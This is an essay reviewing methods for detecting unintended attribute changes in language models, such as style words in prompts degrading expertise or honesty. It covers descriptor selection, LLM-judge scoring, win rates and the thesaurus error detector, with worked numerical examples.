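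The order of the filters affected this list. The count treated each word separately, so "concise" had 12 uses, "short" had 7 and "brief" had 4, one below the minimum of 5. Losing "brief" did no harm because "concise" remained, but an idea that researchers express in several uncommon words could be lost completely. Merging synonyms before counting would be safer. "Humorous" and "creative" were also excluded with 4 uses each.

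A larger gap arises because the descriptors come from prompts, which name the qualities developers want. All 12 remaining descriptors are desirable, so tests based on them can detect a loss of politeness but would not directly reveal that a model had become more dishonest or manipulative.

Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, used 144 single words to track how fine-tuning changes a chatbot's persona. The list includes opposite styles, such as "concise" and "verbose" or "humble" and "arrogant". They describe it as broad rather than comprehensive. For example, it includes "ethical" and "sycophantic" but neither "honest" nor "dishonest".

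Ong and colleagues sorted their 67 behaviours into seven groups based on how people use an assistant: core assistance, coding, research, tutoring, support, creative writing and safety. They fixed the list in advance and did not remove behaviours to fit the results.

Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, took 53 traits from published research on therapy, personality, teaching and AI agents: 17 for a clinician, 19 general traits, 8 for an elementary school teacher and 9 for an agent that carries out tasks. Every trait had to have support in the literature and be distinguishable from the others in its domain. The team also wanted each domain to mix desirable and undesirable traits, but the teaching list, which runs from "patient" to "authentic/dependable", has no obviously bad ones. If a modification made a tutor harsh, testers would have to infer it from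 lower scores for patience and gentleness.

The five studies also chose different prompts and ways of scoring.

| Study | Descriptors | Prompts | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | 210 and 132 words and short phrases | 100 ethical questions; 100 writing requests | Judge compares two texts and may find no difference |
| Cho and colleagues | 12 adjectives | 200 opening messages, half from chatbot logs and half from everyday dialogues | Judge must pick one of two answers |
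| Maiya and colleagues | 144 single words | Random messages from real chatbot users | Judge decides which of two traits an answer shows |
| Ong and colleagues | 67 behaviours, each with a written definition | 96 prompts in six sets | 1 to 4 for 64 behaviours, yes or no for three |
| Zeng and colleagues | 53 traits, each with a description of its high and low ends | 40 questions for each trait | 0 to 100 |

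A developer needs several sources of descriptors. The system prompt and guidelines list the intended qualities, and user complaints describe failures that nobody would request. A language model can suggest opposites and exaggerated versions of each word, such as "arrogant" for "confident".

How broad the list of descriptors should be depends on the product. A broad list suits a general assistant and may catch changes in areas the developer didn't consider, but it takes more work to score and produces more false alarms. A narrow list can include behaviours that general adjectives miss. For example, one of the clinician traits is "rupture recognition", which means noticing that a patient feels misunderstood or has begun to withdraw. But a developer who tested a therapy chatbot only on clinician traits could miss a change in how it answers questions about politics. A reasonable compromise is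 a short general list plus a longer one for the product's main use.

### Removing near-duplicates

The 132-phrase list includes "brief", "concise", "short", "terse" and "telegraphic". If a modification shortened a model's answers, all five scores would probably rise, and a tester counting changed attributes would count one change five times.

Cho and colleagues removed near-duplicates with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a word or text. The usual measure of how close two embeddings u and v are is their cosine similarity:

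similarity = (u · v) / (|u| · |v|)

The top line multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and the bottom line divides by their lengths as vectors. The result is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. With a cut-off of 0.5, the procedure merged "concise" with "short", "expert" with "professional", "helpful" with "informative", and "empathetic" with "caring".

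Some of these merges are debatable. An answer can be professional in tone without any expert knowledge, so a suite that merges "professional" and "expert" could miss a model that lost its knowledge but kept its tone. Embeddings can also place opposites close together, because words like "polite" and "rude" occur in similar sentences. A person should therefore check every proposed merge.

An alternative is to use Goldberg's synonym clusters, where the tester scores several words for each idea and reports the cluster's average. An odd reading of one word then affects the result less, but the suite needs several times as many judgements.

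A tester should also keep some pairs of descriptors with similar meanings, such as "thorough" and "detailed", because a suite with only one of the two could not detect an inadequate update in the other.

### Single words or descriptions of behaviour

A one-word descriptor with no definition is easy to add, and it is what a user would type. Cho and colleagues ask the judge which response is more "expert" or more "friendly". But the judge has to interpret the word, and some words are ambiguous. The list in Open Character Training includes "cool", "organic" and "universal", and a "cool" answer might be calm, unfriendly or fashionable.

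Ong and colleagues begin each rubric with a definition of the behaviour. They define seeking clarification, for instance, as asking targeted questions before giving a substantive answer to an unclear request. Two judges are more likely to agree on whether an answer does that than on whether it is "careful". But a precise definition covers less, so a suite of specific behaviours needs many more entries to cover the same ground. Saucier and Goldberg note, for example, that "sociable" is broader and more abstract than "likes parties".

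Zeng and colleagues describe both ends of each trait. An assertive answer has "confidence, clarity, and decisiveness with minimal hedging", while an answer at the low end is hesitant and overuses caveats. Describing the low end helps because the absence of a trait can take different forms, and a judge might otherwise treat "polite" as the opposite of "assertive". A common problem is that a description combines several qualities, as this one does. Judges may disagree on how to score a clear answer that hedges a lot, because it meets only half of the description. If clarity and confidence both matter to the developer, they should be separate entries.

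Whether to use the bare descriptor or add a gloss depends on the purpose of the test. The bare word, with its ambiguity left in, is appropriate for a study of what happens when users ask for "witty" text. If a developer wants to compare scores between versions in a release test, a gloss is usually worth the extra work. The gloss can also prevent an obvious confusion, for example by telling the judge not to treat a longer answer as more expert.

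### Prompts on which an attribute can appear

Suppose fine-tuning has made a support chatbot worse at calming angry customers, but the tester's prompts all ask for the capitals of countries. If a judge rates de-escalation from 1 to 4, the original and fine-tuned models both get a 1 on every prompt, so the measured change is zero. If the judge has to pick a winner instead, it has no basis for choosing, and the win rate will be close to 50% if its picks are effectively random. Both methods miss the decline because none of the prompts involves an angry customer. A forced choice can also produce a false change if the judge chooses based on some other difference, such as length.

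Many behaviours don't show up in answers to neutral requests, so Ong and colleagues wrote prompts that could elicit a behaviour without naming it. To test refusal, for example, a prompt should make a request that a model might reasonably refuse, without asking it to refuse. Their six sets of 16 prompts cover ambiguous requests such as "Book me a flight," broken code, documents with questions about them, upset users, creative writing tasks, and requests that sound dangerous but may be legitimate.

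Zeng and colleagues don't always follow this rule in their eliciting questions. Their example for "humorous" is "Tell me a joke." Almost any model will respond with humour, which leaves little room to measure an increase. Their question for "rupture recognition" works better because the imagined patient says that opening up always backfires, and the model's reply may or may not acknowledge the mistrust. The team also required every question to make sense on its own, so they replaced words like "this" with the thing they referred to. They varied the length of the questions as well.

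Writing a separate set of questions for each trait gives every trait prompts suited to it, but a search for side effects then requires too many scores. With 53 traits and 40 questions each, a tester would have 2,120 prompts. Scoring one answer to each prompt on every trait would take 112,360 scores per model. Shared sets like those of Ong and colleagues need fewer prompts and scores, because the answer to one angry message can reveal changes in empathy, politeness and patience.

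Sharing prompts has a cost too, because an average over all of them dilutes a change that appears on only a few. If a behaviour can appear in only one of the six sets and drops by 0.6 points there, the average change over all 96 prompts is

(16 × 0.6 + 80 × 0) / 96 = 0.1

points, which is about the smallest effect that this experiment could detect. Testers should therefore also report each attribute on the prompts chosen for it.

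General prompts are still useful. Maiya and colleagues used messages from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, so their results reflect requests people actually make. Eliciting prompts can exaggerate how often a change would matter. To get stronger answers, for instance, Jones and colleagues had GPT-4 rephrase their ethical questions to presume that the act was justified, as in "Why is it okay for a company to test its products on animals?" An effect found on such questions may be weaker on ordinary ones. The type of request can also change the result. Cho and colleagues generally found stronger side effects in everyday conversation than in task-oriented requests. It makes sense to use both general and eliciting prompts and keep their results separate.

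Before running the suite, the tester can check that the prompts can reveal the behaviours. Ong and colleagues steered the model towards each behaviour and checked whether the judge's score for that behaviour rose on the candidate prompts. A developer who can't steer a model could instead use a system prompt to tell the base model to be, for example, condescending, and check that the "condescending" score rises. If it doesn't, the problem may be the prompts, the gloss or the judge, or the model may not have followed the instruction. In any of these cases, a later finding of "no change" would be weak evidence that an edit hadn't made the model more condescending.

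### Generating and scoring the answers

The two answers in a pair should differ only because of the modification. When Jones and colleagues tested edits, they also had the model edit the comparison text, using an instruction that named no attribute. Otherwise the judge might have detected the effects of editing in general, such as smoother prose.

The tester should write down the expected changes before generating any answers, because after seeing the results it is easy to find a reason why a drop in friendliness was expected. Jones and colleagues had people label pairs of phrases as expected, unexpected or neither without showing them any outputs. Cho and colleagues looked at the results before choosing the five side effects they tried to repair, which is reasonable for picking strong examples but not for deciding whether a release passes.

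In paired comparisons, the rule for ties can change the conclusion. Cho and colleagues don't allow ties, which simplifies the arithmetic but forces the judge to guess when neither answer shows the attribute. Jones and colleagues let the judge declare a tie, which they count against the predicted change. Their rule is a cautious way to confirm a prediction, but it would mislead a developer who read the result as an ordinary win rate. If 80% of pairs are ties and the modified model wins all the rest, its score is 20%, which looks like a steep fall. Counting each tie as half a win gives 60%.

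Graded scoring avoids the problem of ties but takes more preparation. Ong and colleagues' rubrics include a description and a worked example for every level, so the 64 behaviours with four levels needed 256 examples. A language model drafted the examples and people checked them. Three other behaviours, including offering a harmless alternative when declining a request, had no sensible middle levels, so each got a yes-or-no question instead.

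### A worked example

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a company fine-tunes its assistant to give more concise answers and wants to know what else has changed. Its testers collect 90 candidate descriptors from the system prompt, user complaints, published lists and a language model's suggestions. After merging synonyms and dropping words that don't apply to the product, they have 40. They keep both "concise" and "direct" because they expect the two to rise together.

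Each descriptor gets a short definition. The definition of "condescending" is: "Treats the user as less capable than the message suggests, for example by calling a question obvious. Low: explains at the user's level without comment on their ability."

The testers then choose 200 prompts, of which 120 are ordinary user messages. The other 80 give particular attributes a chance to appear: 30 are from users who admit they are confused, 25 are from users who are upset, and 25 are about questions with uncertain answers. The testers record which descriptors each group is for and what changes they expect. They check the prompts by instructing the base model to show each attribute.

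Both models answer every prompt once, which gives 400 answers. With 40 descriptors and 200 pairs, the judge has 40 × 200 = 8,000 comparisons to make. Because judges can favour an answer for its position, the testers run each comparison again with the order swapped, for a total of 16,000. If the judge picks the same answer both times, that answer wins. If the choice changes with the order, the pair is a tie. The win rate is

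win rate = (wins + ½ · ties) / 200

Graded scoring would also have taken 16,000 judgements, one for each of the 400 answers on each of the 40 descriptors. With a third model, grading would take 24,000 judgements, and comparing every pair of models in both orders would take 48,000.

The table shows five of the 40 descriptors.

| Descriptor | Expected change | Wins for modified model | Losses | Ties | Win rate |
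|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| concise (target) | rise | 176 | 12 | 12 | 91% |
| direct | rise | 70 | 66 | 64 | 51% |
| detailed | fall | 14 | 170 | 16 | 11% |
| expert | none | 52 | 118 | 30 | 33.5% |
| condescending | none | 24 | 16 | 160 | 52% |

The fine-tuning worked, and the company had already accepted the loss of detail. The testers had expected "direct" to rise with "concise", but it hardly changed, which looks like an inadequate update. Perhaps the answers got shorter but still open with a general remark. The fall in "expert" may be a side effect. The testers should read some of the losing answers, because the judge may have rated answers as less expert just for being shorter, despite the gloss.

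"Condescending" seems unchanged at 52%, but 160 of its 200 pairs are ties, mostly because few of the prompts gave either model an occasion to talk down to anyone. The testers had chosen the 30 messages from confused users for this attribute. On those, the modified model has 21 wins, 3 losses and 6 ties:

(21 + ½ · 6) / 30 = 80%

The shorter answers may have lost the sentences that reassured a confused user, leaving only a blunt correction. On the other 170 prompts the win rate is 47%, so a suite of only ordinary messages would probably have missed the change. The testers assigned these 30 prompts to "condescending" before they saw any answers, so the 80% did not come from searching the results for a group that happened to look bad.

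## How can a tester tell an unexpected change from an expected one?

A score can show that an attribute changed, but not whether people would have expected the change. When a developer makes a single modification, testers can write down their expectations beforehand. This becomes impractical when a model has to respond properly to hundreds of words, because each word could affect every other attribute. Jones and colleagues designed the thesaurus error detector (TED) for this case. TED compares how a model treats pairs of words with how people expect them to be related, then tests the pairs where the two disagree.

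### Operational semantics

Jones and colleagues use the term operational semantics for how a phrase in the prompt changes a model's output. For Llama 3 8B, the operational semantics of "enthusiastic" goes beyond the dictionary meaning and includes adding exclamation marks and, as the article about the James Webb telescope showed, dubious discoveries. Two phrases have similar operational semantics if they change the output in similar ways, even if their dictionary meanings differ.

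TED needs two thesauruses, one for the model and one for people's expectations. Each is a table that assigns every pair of phrases 1 for similar, −1 for dissimilar or 0 for neither.

### The model's thesaurus

The direct way to fill in the model's thesaurus would be to generate texts with each phrase and have a judge compare the texts on every other phrase. The paper's two experiments involved 27,084 possible pairs of phrases, so using 100 prompts per pair would require 2.7 million comparisons. TED instead uses an estimate that takes less work and needs no judge.

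The model first answers 100 ethical questions and edits each answer to fit a phrase, for example to make it more enthusiastic. The researchers then calculate how the neutral instruction "Edit RESPONSE" would have to change to make the enthusiastic text more probable. The model represents the word "Edit" as a list of numbers, called its embedding. The gradient measures how quickly the log-probability of the enthusiastic text changes as each number increases. Together, these rates form a direction. Moving the embedding a small step in this direction raises the probability of the enthusiastic text more than an equally small step in any other direction, so the neutral instruction works more like a request for enthusiasm.

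The vector for phrase w is the average of these gradients over all the questions:

e(w) = (1/n) · Σᵢ ∇ log p( oᵢ | xᵢ )

Here xᵢ is the neutral prompt for the i-th question, oᵢ is the text the model wrote when the prompt included w, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the embedding of "Edit". The experiments used n = 100. Averaging reduces the influence of any one question, although the gradients for a given phrase were already very similar across questions. The choice of "Edit" was arbitrary, and Jones and colleagues expected other tokens or internal activations to work as well. A gradient describes only very small changes, so the vector only approximates the effect of adding a whole word.

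The researchers compared the vectors by cosine similarity. For Llama 3 8B, two phrases counted as similar at 0.98 or above and as dissimilar below −0.5. For Mistral 7B, the cut-offs were 0.93 and −0.1. The researchers aimed to make the cut-offs as extreme as possible without eliminating every pair. Because the cut-offs differ between models, a pair at 0.95 would be similar for Mistral but neutral for Llama.

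Much of the result is expected. In both models, the vectors for words that describe short texts are similar to each other, as are the vectors for words that describe emotional texts. But Mistral's vector for "historical" is close to its vector for "negative", and Llama's vector for "cynical" is closer to its vector for "investigative" than to its vector for "negative".

### The human thesaurus

To learn which changes people expect, Jones and colleagues recruited ten workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Candidates had to explain their reasoning in writing, and the researchers rejected those who seemed to be using AI. In a typical question, the worker imagined telling someone to edit prose so it "is more clear" and getting a result that "is more existential", then marked the change as expected or unexpected, or said they were unsure. Llama 3 8B had generated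 a short definition of each phrase.

Three workers labelled each pair, and the label counted only if all three agreed. They agreed on most pairs and gave three different answers on fewer than 4%. Requiring unanimity discards some data, but if people disagree about what "witty" implies, their answers are a weak basis for calling the model's behaviour an error.

The researchers greatly reduced the labelling by building the model's thesaurus first. A pair can reveal a disagreement only if it is similar or dissimilar in the model's thesaurus, and 1,260 of the 27,084 pairs met this condition. The workers therefore gave 3,780 answers instead of 81,252. At the advertised minimum of 7 cents per answer, this reduces the cost from about $5,700 to $265. The drawback is that nobody checks pairs that are neutral in the model's thesaurus, however strange their effect on the output.

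Jones and colleagues built a second version of the human thesaurus by having GPT-4 predict what people would expect. These predictions were cheap enough to collect for far more pairs.

### One pair from start to finish

TED flags a pair when the two thesauruses have opposite values.

| Model's thesaurus | People's label | What TED predicts |
|---|---|---|
| similar (1) | unexpected (−1) | side effect |
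| dissimilar (−1) | expected (1) | inadequate update |
| similar (1) | expected (1) | nothing, since they agree |
| dissimilar (−1) | unexpected (−1) | nothing, since they agree |
| neutral, or no unanimous label | | nothing |

Take "enthusiastic" and "obnoxious" in Llama 3 8B. The real vectors have thousands of entries, but suppose they had only three, with (4, 3, 0) for "enthusiastic" and (4, 3, 1) for "obnoxious". Then

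similarity = (4·4 + 3·3 + 0·1) / (√25 · √26) = 25 / 25.5 ≈ 0.981

This is just above 0.98, so the model's thesaurus has a 1. All three workers said that asking for more enthusiastic text should not make the text more obnoxious, so the human thesaurus has a −1. Because the two entries differ, TED predicts a side effect.

The tester still has to check the prediction against real outputs. Llama wrote 100 texts with "enthusiastic" in the request and 100 without it, and GPT-4 judged the text from the "enthusiastic" request more obnoxious in 99 of the 100 comparisons. The pair's success rate, the share of comparisons that show the predicted change, is 99%.

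"Professional" and "terse" are an example of the other kind of disagreement. Their vectors pointed in clearly different directions, but the workers expected more professional text to be terser. TED predicted an inadequate update. Llama's "professional" texts were less terse than the neutral ones in 56 comparisons and terser in 44, which weakly supports the prediction.

### Results for side effects

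The first experiment, output editing, imitates the self-editing step in Constitutional AI, Anthropic's constitution-based training. The models edited their answers to 100 new ethical questions. The second experiment, inference steering, imitates users who ask for a "witty" essay or a "persuasive" letter. It used the same vectors with 100 writing requests, so it also tested whether vectors derived from edits about ethics could predict behaviour on ordinary requests.

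Jones and colleagues compared TED with a semantic-only baseline to find out what the gradients contribute. For side effects, the baseline picks pairs labelled as unexpected without using the model's thesaurus. The researchers tested about 30 random pairs per condition, with 100 prompts each.

| Experiment | Model | Labels from | Average success, TED | Average success, baseline | Pairs at 90% or more, TED | Pairs at 90% or more, baseline |
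|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output editing | Llama 3 8B | people | 85.6% | 43.2% | 57% | 7% |
| Output editing | Mistral 7B | people | 71.0% | 44.0% | 23% | 13% |
| Output editing | Llama 3 8B | GPT-4 | 62.7% | 31.6% | 23% | 0% |
| Output editing | Mistral 7B | GPT-4 | 75.5% | 51.1% | 31% | 12% |
| Inference steering | Llama 3 8B | people | 79.7% | 48.1% | 57% | 10% |
| Inference steering | Mistral 7B | people | 66.5% | 36.6% | 40% | 10% |
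| Inference steering | Llama 3 8B | GPT-4 | 66.7% | 36.6% | 40% | 7% |
| Inference steering | Mistral 7B | GPT-4 | 73.5% | 51.9% | 52% | 9% |

TED beat the baseline in every row. In the first row, 17 of its 30 pairs reached 90%, compared with 2 of the baseline's 30. The published margin of error for the 85.6% average is 0.6 points, but this wrongly treats all 3,000 comparisons as independent, when each pair contributes 100 of them. The spread between pairs implies a standard error of about 3 points, which is still much smaller than the 42-point gap.

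However, "humorous" or "quirky" was the requested word in 21 of those 30 pairs, and in 13 of the 17 that reached 90%. The result is therefore strong evidence about how these two words affect Llama's edits, but much weaker evidence about the other words on the list.

Workers labelled only pairs already selected using a model's thesaurus, so the human-label baseline presumably drew on those same pairs. GPT-4's labels did not depend on this selection, which makes TED's comparison with the GPT-4 baseline cleaner. TED's average advantage in that comparison ranged from 22 to 31 points.

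The best-known examples come from the pairs that GPT-4 labelled:

| Task | Model | Requested | Rose compared with neutral text | Share of comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | Llama 3 8B | humorous | inaccurate | 100% |
| Writing | Llama 3 8B | enthusiastic | dishonest | 97% |
| Writing | Llama 3 8B | playful | harmful | 95% |
| Writing | Mistral 7B | witty | disrespectful | 98% |
| Editing | Mistral 7B | value of freedom | manipulative | 85% |
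| Editing | Mistral 7B | witty | harassing | 78% |
| Editing | Llama 3 8B | enthusiastic | unpleasant | 75% |

"Value of freedom" is the most worrying entry for developers because the phrase comes from Anthropic's constitution and training on such edits could reinforce manipulation. But the experiment did not include that training, and Mistral is not the model Anthropic was training.

A flag needs to be tested before it counts as a finding. TED also predicted that five moral phrases would make Mistral's edits more "unethical". The prediction held in 63% of comparisons for "value of freedom", but in only 9% to 17% for equality, humility, discouraging cruelty, and "life, liberty, and personal security". For those four phrases, GPT-4 usually judged the neutral edit more unethical.

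### Results for inadequate updates

TED was much less successful at finding attributes that fail to change as people expect. With human labels, it had few pairs to test.

| Experiment | Model | Pairs | Average success, TED | Average success, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output editing | Llama 3 8B | 2 | 61.5% | 14.1% |
| Output editing | Mistral 7B | 11 | 30.4% | 10.9% |
| Inference steering | Llama 3 8B | 3 | 28.0% | 12.2% |
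| Inference steering | Mistral 7B | 11 | 29.8% | 6.6% |

The Llama averages come from only two and three pairs, too few to support a conclusion. Mistral's averages of about 30% mean that the attribute usually rose, as people expected. For instance, when Mistral edited texts to be more "evidence-based", GPT-4 judged the results more formal 94% of the time. The expected attribute rose in most comparisons for 8 of the 11 editing pairs, so most of these flags were false alarms.

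Part of the trouble is that TED's design detects only reversals, which may be rare. An attribute that doesn't change would probably have a vector at roughly right angles to the requested one, with a similarity near zero, which TED classes as neutral and never flags. If requesting "thorough" left "detailed" unchanged, for example, TED would probably miss it. The test has the same bias. It counts a prediction as correct only if the attribute falls, so a verdict of "no difference" counts against the prediction, even though inadequate updates often produce that verdict. Jones and colleagues suggest that inadequate updates are less common than side effects, or that TED produces more false positives for them.

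GPT-4's labels provided more pairs, but some of the labels are wrong. For example, they count it as a failure that Llama did not become more "elegant" when asked to be "misanthropic", though nobody would expect it to. In the two lists of 30 pairs for Llama, 59 of the 60 pairs include "elegant", "coherent" or "not preachy", so a few phrases with unusual vectors probably account for nearly all of these flags. One list also disagrees with the paper's summary, which gives an average success rate of 34.7% for Llama's writing, while the individual results average 54.8%. The GPT-4 figures for inadequate updates are therefore best set aside.

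### Unexpected or merely unwelcome

Workers were instructed to mark a change as unexpected if it made the text worse, with "insulting, angry, hateful" as examples. A worker who thought provocative writing often comes across as arrogant could still reasonably mark arrogance as "unexpected", because it makes the text worse. Since the label covers both surprise and disapproval, the human thesaurus cannot separate the two.

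Some of the flagged changes are reasonable consequences of the request. The ethical questions included why it might be okay for companies to use prison labour, or for a person to choose an unnecessary amputation. A humorous answer to either will almost inevitably offend some readers. In one example, Llama joked that a man seeking amputation might want to be a pirate. A human comedian given the same assignment might well have made a similar joke. The prompts made this more likely by asking for "maximally" humorous text, which Jones and colleagues did to bring out the behaviour more reliably.

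Jones and colleagues judge a side effect by whether the model does what the person who wrote the prompt expects, and they explicitly leave aside whether the effect is a reasonable implication of the word. This standard is fair when the side effect harms that person. Someone who asks for an enthusiastic article about a telescope and gets one containing a false discovery will not be satisfied to learn that enthusiasm and exaggeration often go together. But the standard needs a clean measure of expectations, and the instruction about worse text undermines that measure.

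GPT-4's labels were unreliable in a different way. GPT-4 labeled it unexpected that a "brief" text is "terse" and that a "playful" one is "whimsical". Llama scored 97% and 100% on these pairs, which makes TED look more successful even though Llama did nothing odd. GPT-4 also labeled the pair "enthusiastic" and "dishonest" as unexpected, but most people would probably agree with that label.

A tester can avoid much of this confusion by answering two questions about each change: "Would you expect it?" and "Would you accept it?" For example, a tester might expect a request for "provocative" text to make the output more "offensive", but not accept that change. The developer would then know that the model had responded to the word as expected and that the word was a poor choice. If a request for playful text also made the output more accurate, the tester might not expect the change but would accept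 it, so it would not need fixing.

### What a success rate leaves out

A success rate, like a win rate, doesn't measure the absolute level of an attribute. GPT-4 judged one of Mistral's humorous essays more hateful than the neutral essay. The humorous essay described old farming methods as "Grandpa's" and promised a laugh a minute. Llama's quirky article on data privacy, which was judged more harmful, opened by warning readers that their toaster was watching them. Neither would alarm a developer who read it. The most important pairs therefore need a graded score or a human review of the outputs before anyone decides that the model has become hateful or harmful.

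If a word had no effect on an attribute and the judge always picked a side, the success rate would be 50%. The baseline's success rates, mostly between 32% and 52%, therefore do not mean that a third to a half of all unexpected changes occur. The share of pairs with high success rates is more informative. With human labels on Llama's edits, 20% of the baseline's pairs succeeded more than 70% of the time, compared with 77% of TED's. So strong side effects are not rare even among pairs chosen without the gradients, and TED raises the odds of finding one.

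The experiments also measured how often TED's flags were right, but not how many side effects it missed. For Mistral's edits with GPT-4's labels, 36% of the baseline's pairs succeeded more than 70% of the time. Some of those labels are doubtful, but if at least half are correct, many real side effects probably fall below TED's strict similarity cut-off. In that case, a short list of flags would not show that the remaining words are safe.

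Jones and colleagues argue that their figures may understate TED's performance, because ties count as failures and affected TED's pairs more than the baseline's. They also consider even a low success rate informative, since a change that appears on 30% of prompts can still reach many users. In a small sample, GPT-4's choices mostly matched those of human raters.

Another limitation is that cosine similarity is the same in both directions, while Jones and colleagues point out that the real effects can differ. Edits for "intelligent" always produced engaging text, but edits for "engaging" did not always produce intelligent text. Ong and colleagues found larger differences in activation steering. Among pairs of behaviours that each significantly affected the other, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. No symmetric measure could correctly predict both effects in such a pair. Their vectors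 came from activations rather than gradients, so the percentages may not apply to TED.

### Larger models and other modifications

Jones and colleagues tested Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, which were small even then and have since been replaced by far more capable models. A stronger model may be able to write an enthusiastic article without inventing anything, so the 97% is not a reliable estimate for current assistants. The general problem may persist, though, because words like "enthusiastic" are still ambiguous. To rerun TED on a newer model, a tester needs access to its weights, because the gradients cannot be calculated from outputs alone. The developer has that access, but outside testers of commercial models do not.

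Two studies from 2026 skip the screening step and measure every combination directly. Cho and colleagues measured all 144 combinations of 12 style words, and this approach let them include GPT-5-mini, a commercial model. Ong and colleagues measured every combination of the behaviours they could steer. Direct measurement avoids TED's misses and false alarms, but the amount of judging grows with the square of the number of words.

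Cho and colleagues call "unintended" inherently subjective, so a tester has to decide which changes count as unexpected. They looked for significant drops in attributes that they judged should have stayed the same or risen. Using their own judgment is quicker than running a survey, but another team might choose differently, and customers may understand a word such as "efficient" differently from researchers.

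Another approach is to judge changes against the user's goal. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) models user goals in a space with several dimensions, so a goal can specify what should stay the same as well as what should change. If a user wants a text to be simpler but no less formal, a loss of formality is by definition a side effect, and the tester doesn't have to guess what "simple" usually implies. But real users seldom specify their goals this fully.

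TED was designed for words in prompts, and its gradient step does not transfer directly to a fine-tuned model, where no phrase in the prompt produces the change. Its human labeling step transfers easily. A developer who fine-tunes an assistant to be more concise and tracks 40 descriptors has only 40 pairs to label, each with "concise" as the cause. Three people can label them all with 120 answers, so the developer doesn't need to screen the pairs first. If the labelers answer before anyone sees the scores, and judge separately whether they would expect each change and whether they would accept it, the developer can compare their labels with the measured changes. Pairs on which the three disagree are worth discussing with the product's owners, since users will probably disagree about them too.

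## Which other attributes move when a prompt asks for one?

Adding a style word to a system prompt is the mildest modification a developer can make, since deleting the word undoes it. It is also common. Of the 342 chatbot agents that Cho and colleagues found in published papers, 52% had a prompt with exactly one style word. But a single style word can change many other attributes. Cho and colleagues measured these changes with an LLM judge, while Chang and colleagues used fixed formulas.

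### What one adjective changes

Cho and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3 8B on the 12 style words they had collected from those papers. The system prompt named a topic and added a sentence such as "Please be concise in your response," which the neutral prompt left out. For each of 200 opening messages, they collected five replies per style word and one neutral reply. This gives 200 × (12 × 5 + 1) = 12,200 replies, the stated size of their dataset, CASSE, although three models would have produced three times as many. Qwen3-8B then compared the styled replies with the neutral reply to the same message on all 12 attributes.

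The results form a cross-effect matrix, with a row for each word in the prompt, a column for each attribute the judge looked for, and a win rate against the neutral reply in each cell. Averaged over the three models, replies to the "concise" prompt had win rates of 25.6% for "expert", 23.2% for "helpful" and 44.9% for "impartial". The judge therefore found the neutral reply more expert in about three of four comparisons, while the effect on impartiality was slight.

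The row for "efficient" is similar but milder, with 37.8% for "expert" (34.6% in another passage of the paper) and 33.8% for "helpful". Both words made replies shorter than the neutral ones in about four out of five comparisons, so the judge was probably not just rewarding length, though the concise replies may have been even shorter.

Short answers may sound less expert, and some evidence suggests they can also be less accurate. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on questions, some based on satire and misinformation, such as which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions after an election. Three LLM judges checked the answers against reference information. With instructions like "Answer the question briefly", 11 of the 17 models became significantly worse at resisting misinformation, by up to 20%. Rejecting a false premise usually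 takes a sentence or two of explanation, which a model may leave out when it has to be brief.

How two attributes affect each other often depends on which one the prompt asks for. Cho and colleagues report three pairs in which asking for one attribute increases the other, but asking for the second decreases the first.

| Word in the prompt | Attribute judged | Win rate | Win rate with the two words swapped |
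|---|---|---|---|
| expert | efficient | 66.0% | 37.8% |
| impartial | concise | 57.7% | 44.9% |
| empathetic | impartial | 57.6% | 40.1% |

Asking for "expert" replies made them seem more efficient to the judge, but asking for "efficient" replies made them seem less expert. Cho and colleagues suggest that expertise includes efficiency, while forced efficiency sacrifices depth. The expert replies lost on "concise", with a win rate of 42.5%, so the judge evidently did not treat "efficient" as a synonym for "short".

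Averages over three models hide large differences. With Llama 3, asking for "impartial" generally raised the other attributes in task-oriented requests but lowered most of them in everyday conversation. In task-oriented requests, side effects were weak for GPT-5-mini and strong for Qwen3-8B. Developers therefore need results for the model and type of conversation they are working with.

The study also collected only one neutral reply per message for each model, so an unusually dull neutral reply could make all 60 styled replies to that message look better. With 200 messages, this is unlikely to explain an effect as large as the one on "expert", but a win rate of 55% could be noise.

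### Asking for the lost trait as well

One fix is to name both attributes in the prompt. Cho and colleagues tried this on five pairs where the requested style had weakened another attribute. They also tried steering the model's activations towards the weakened attribute. The table gives win rates against neutral replies on held-out test messages.

| Model | Requested / lost attribute | Requested: original prompt | Requested: both words | Requested: steering | Lost: original prompt | Lost: both words | Lost: steering |
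|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | concise / expert | 81.2% | 48.2% | 36.7% | 28.1% | 70.9% | 66.0% |
| Llama 3 | efficient / helpful | 53.2% | 39.4% | 31.5% | 29.1% | 94.5% | 94.1% |
| Llama 3 | curious / empathetic | 82.2% | 93.4% | 94.0% | 43.8% | 87.8% | 82.0% |
| Qwen3 | engaging / impartial | 98.2% | 99.0% | 94.8% | 30.4% | 48.4% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3 | polite / efficient | 69.7% | 98.3% | 95.9% | 44.0% | 64.1% | 45.9% |

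Both repairs raised the lost attribute in every pair. However, when the prompt asked for both "concise" and "expert", the original request for "concise" lost its whole effect. The win rate for "concise" was 48.2%, no better than with no style instruction. Asking for "expert" alone gave almost the same result, 47.9% for "concise" and 70.9% for "expert", so adding "concise" changed almost nothing. The win rate for "efficient" also ended up below 50%.

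The other three pairs had better results. "Engaging" stayed above 94% while impartiality returned roughly to the neutral level, and "curious" and "polite" became stronger. Evidently, only some requests conflict. Reversing the order of the two words did not remove the trade-offs. Adding a second adjective also changed attributes outside the pair, including politeness and engagement, so a developer who adds one has to rerun the whole suite.

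Some of the gains may come from a change in how the prompts opened. According to the paper's appendix, the repair prompts began with "You are a helpful assistant", which the original prompts did not. Asking for "helpful" alone gave a win rate of only 59.9% on helpfulness, so 94.5% for "efficient" and "helpful" together is suspiciously high. Asking for "efficient" alone reduced the win rate for "polite" to 22.1%, yet adding it to "polite" raised that rate from 69.7% to 98.3%. The changed opening is at least as plausible an explanation as the one Cho and colleagues give, which is that the judge finds a polite agent more polite if it is also efficient.

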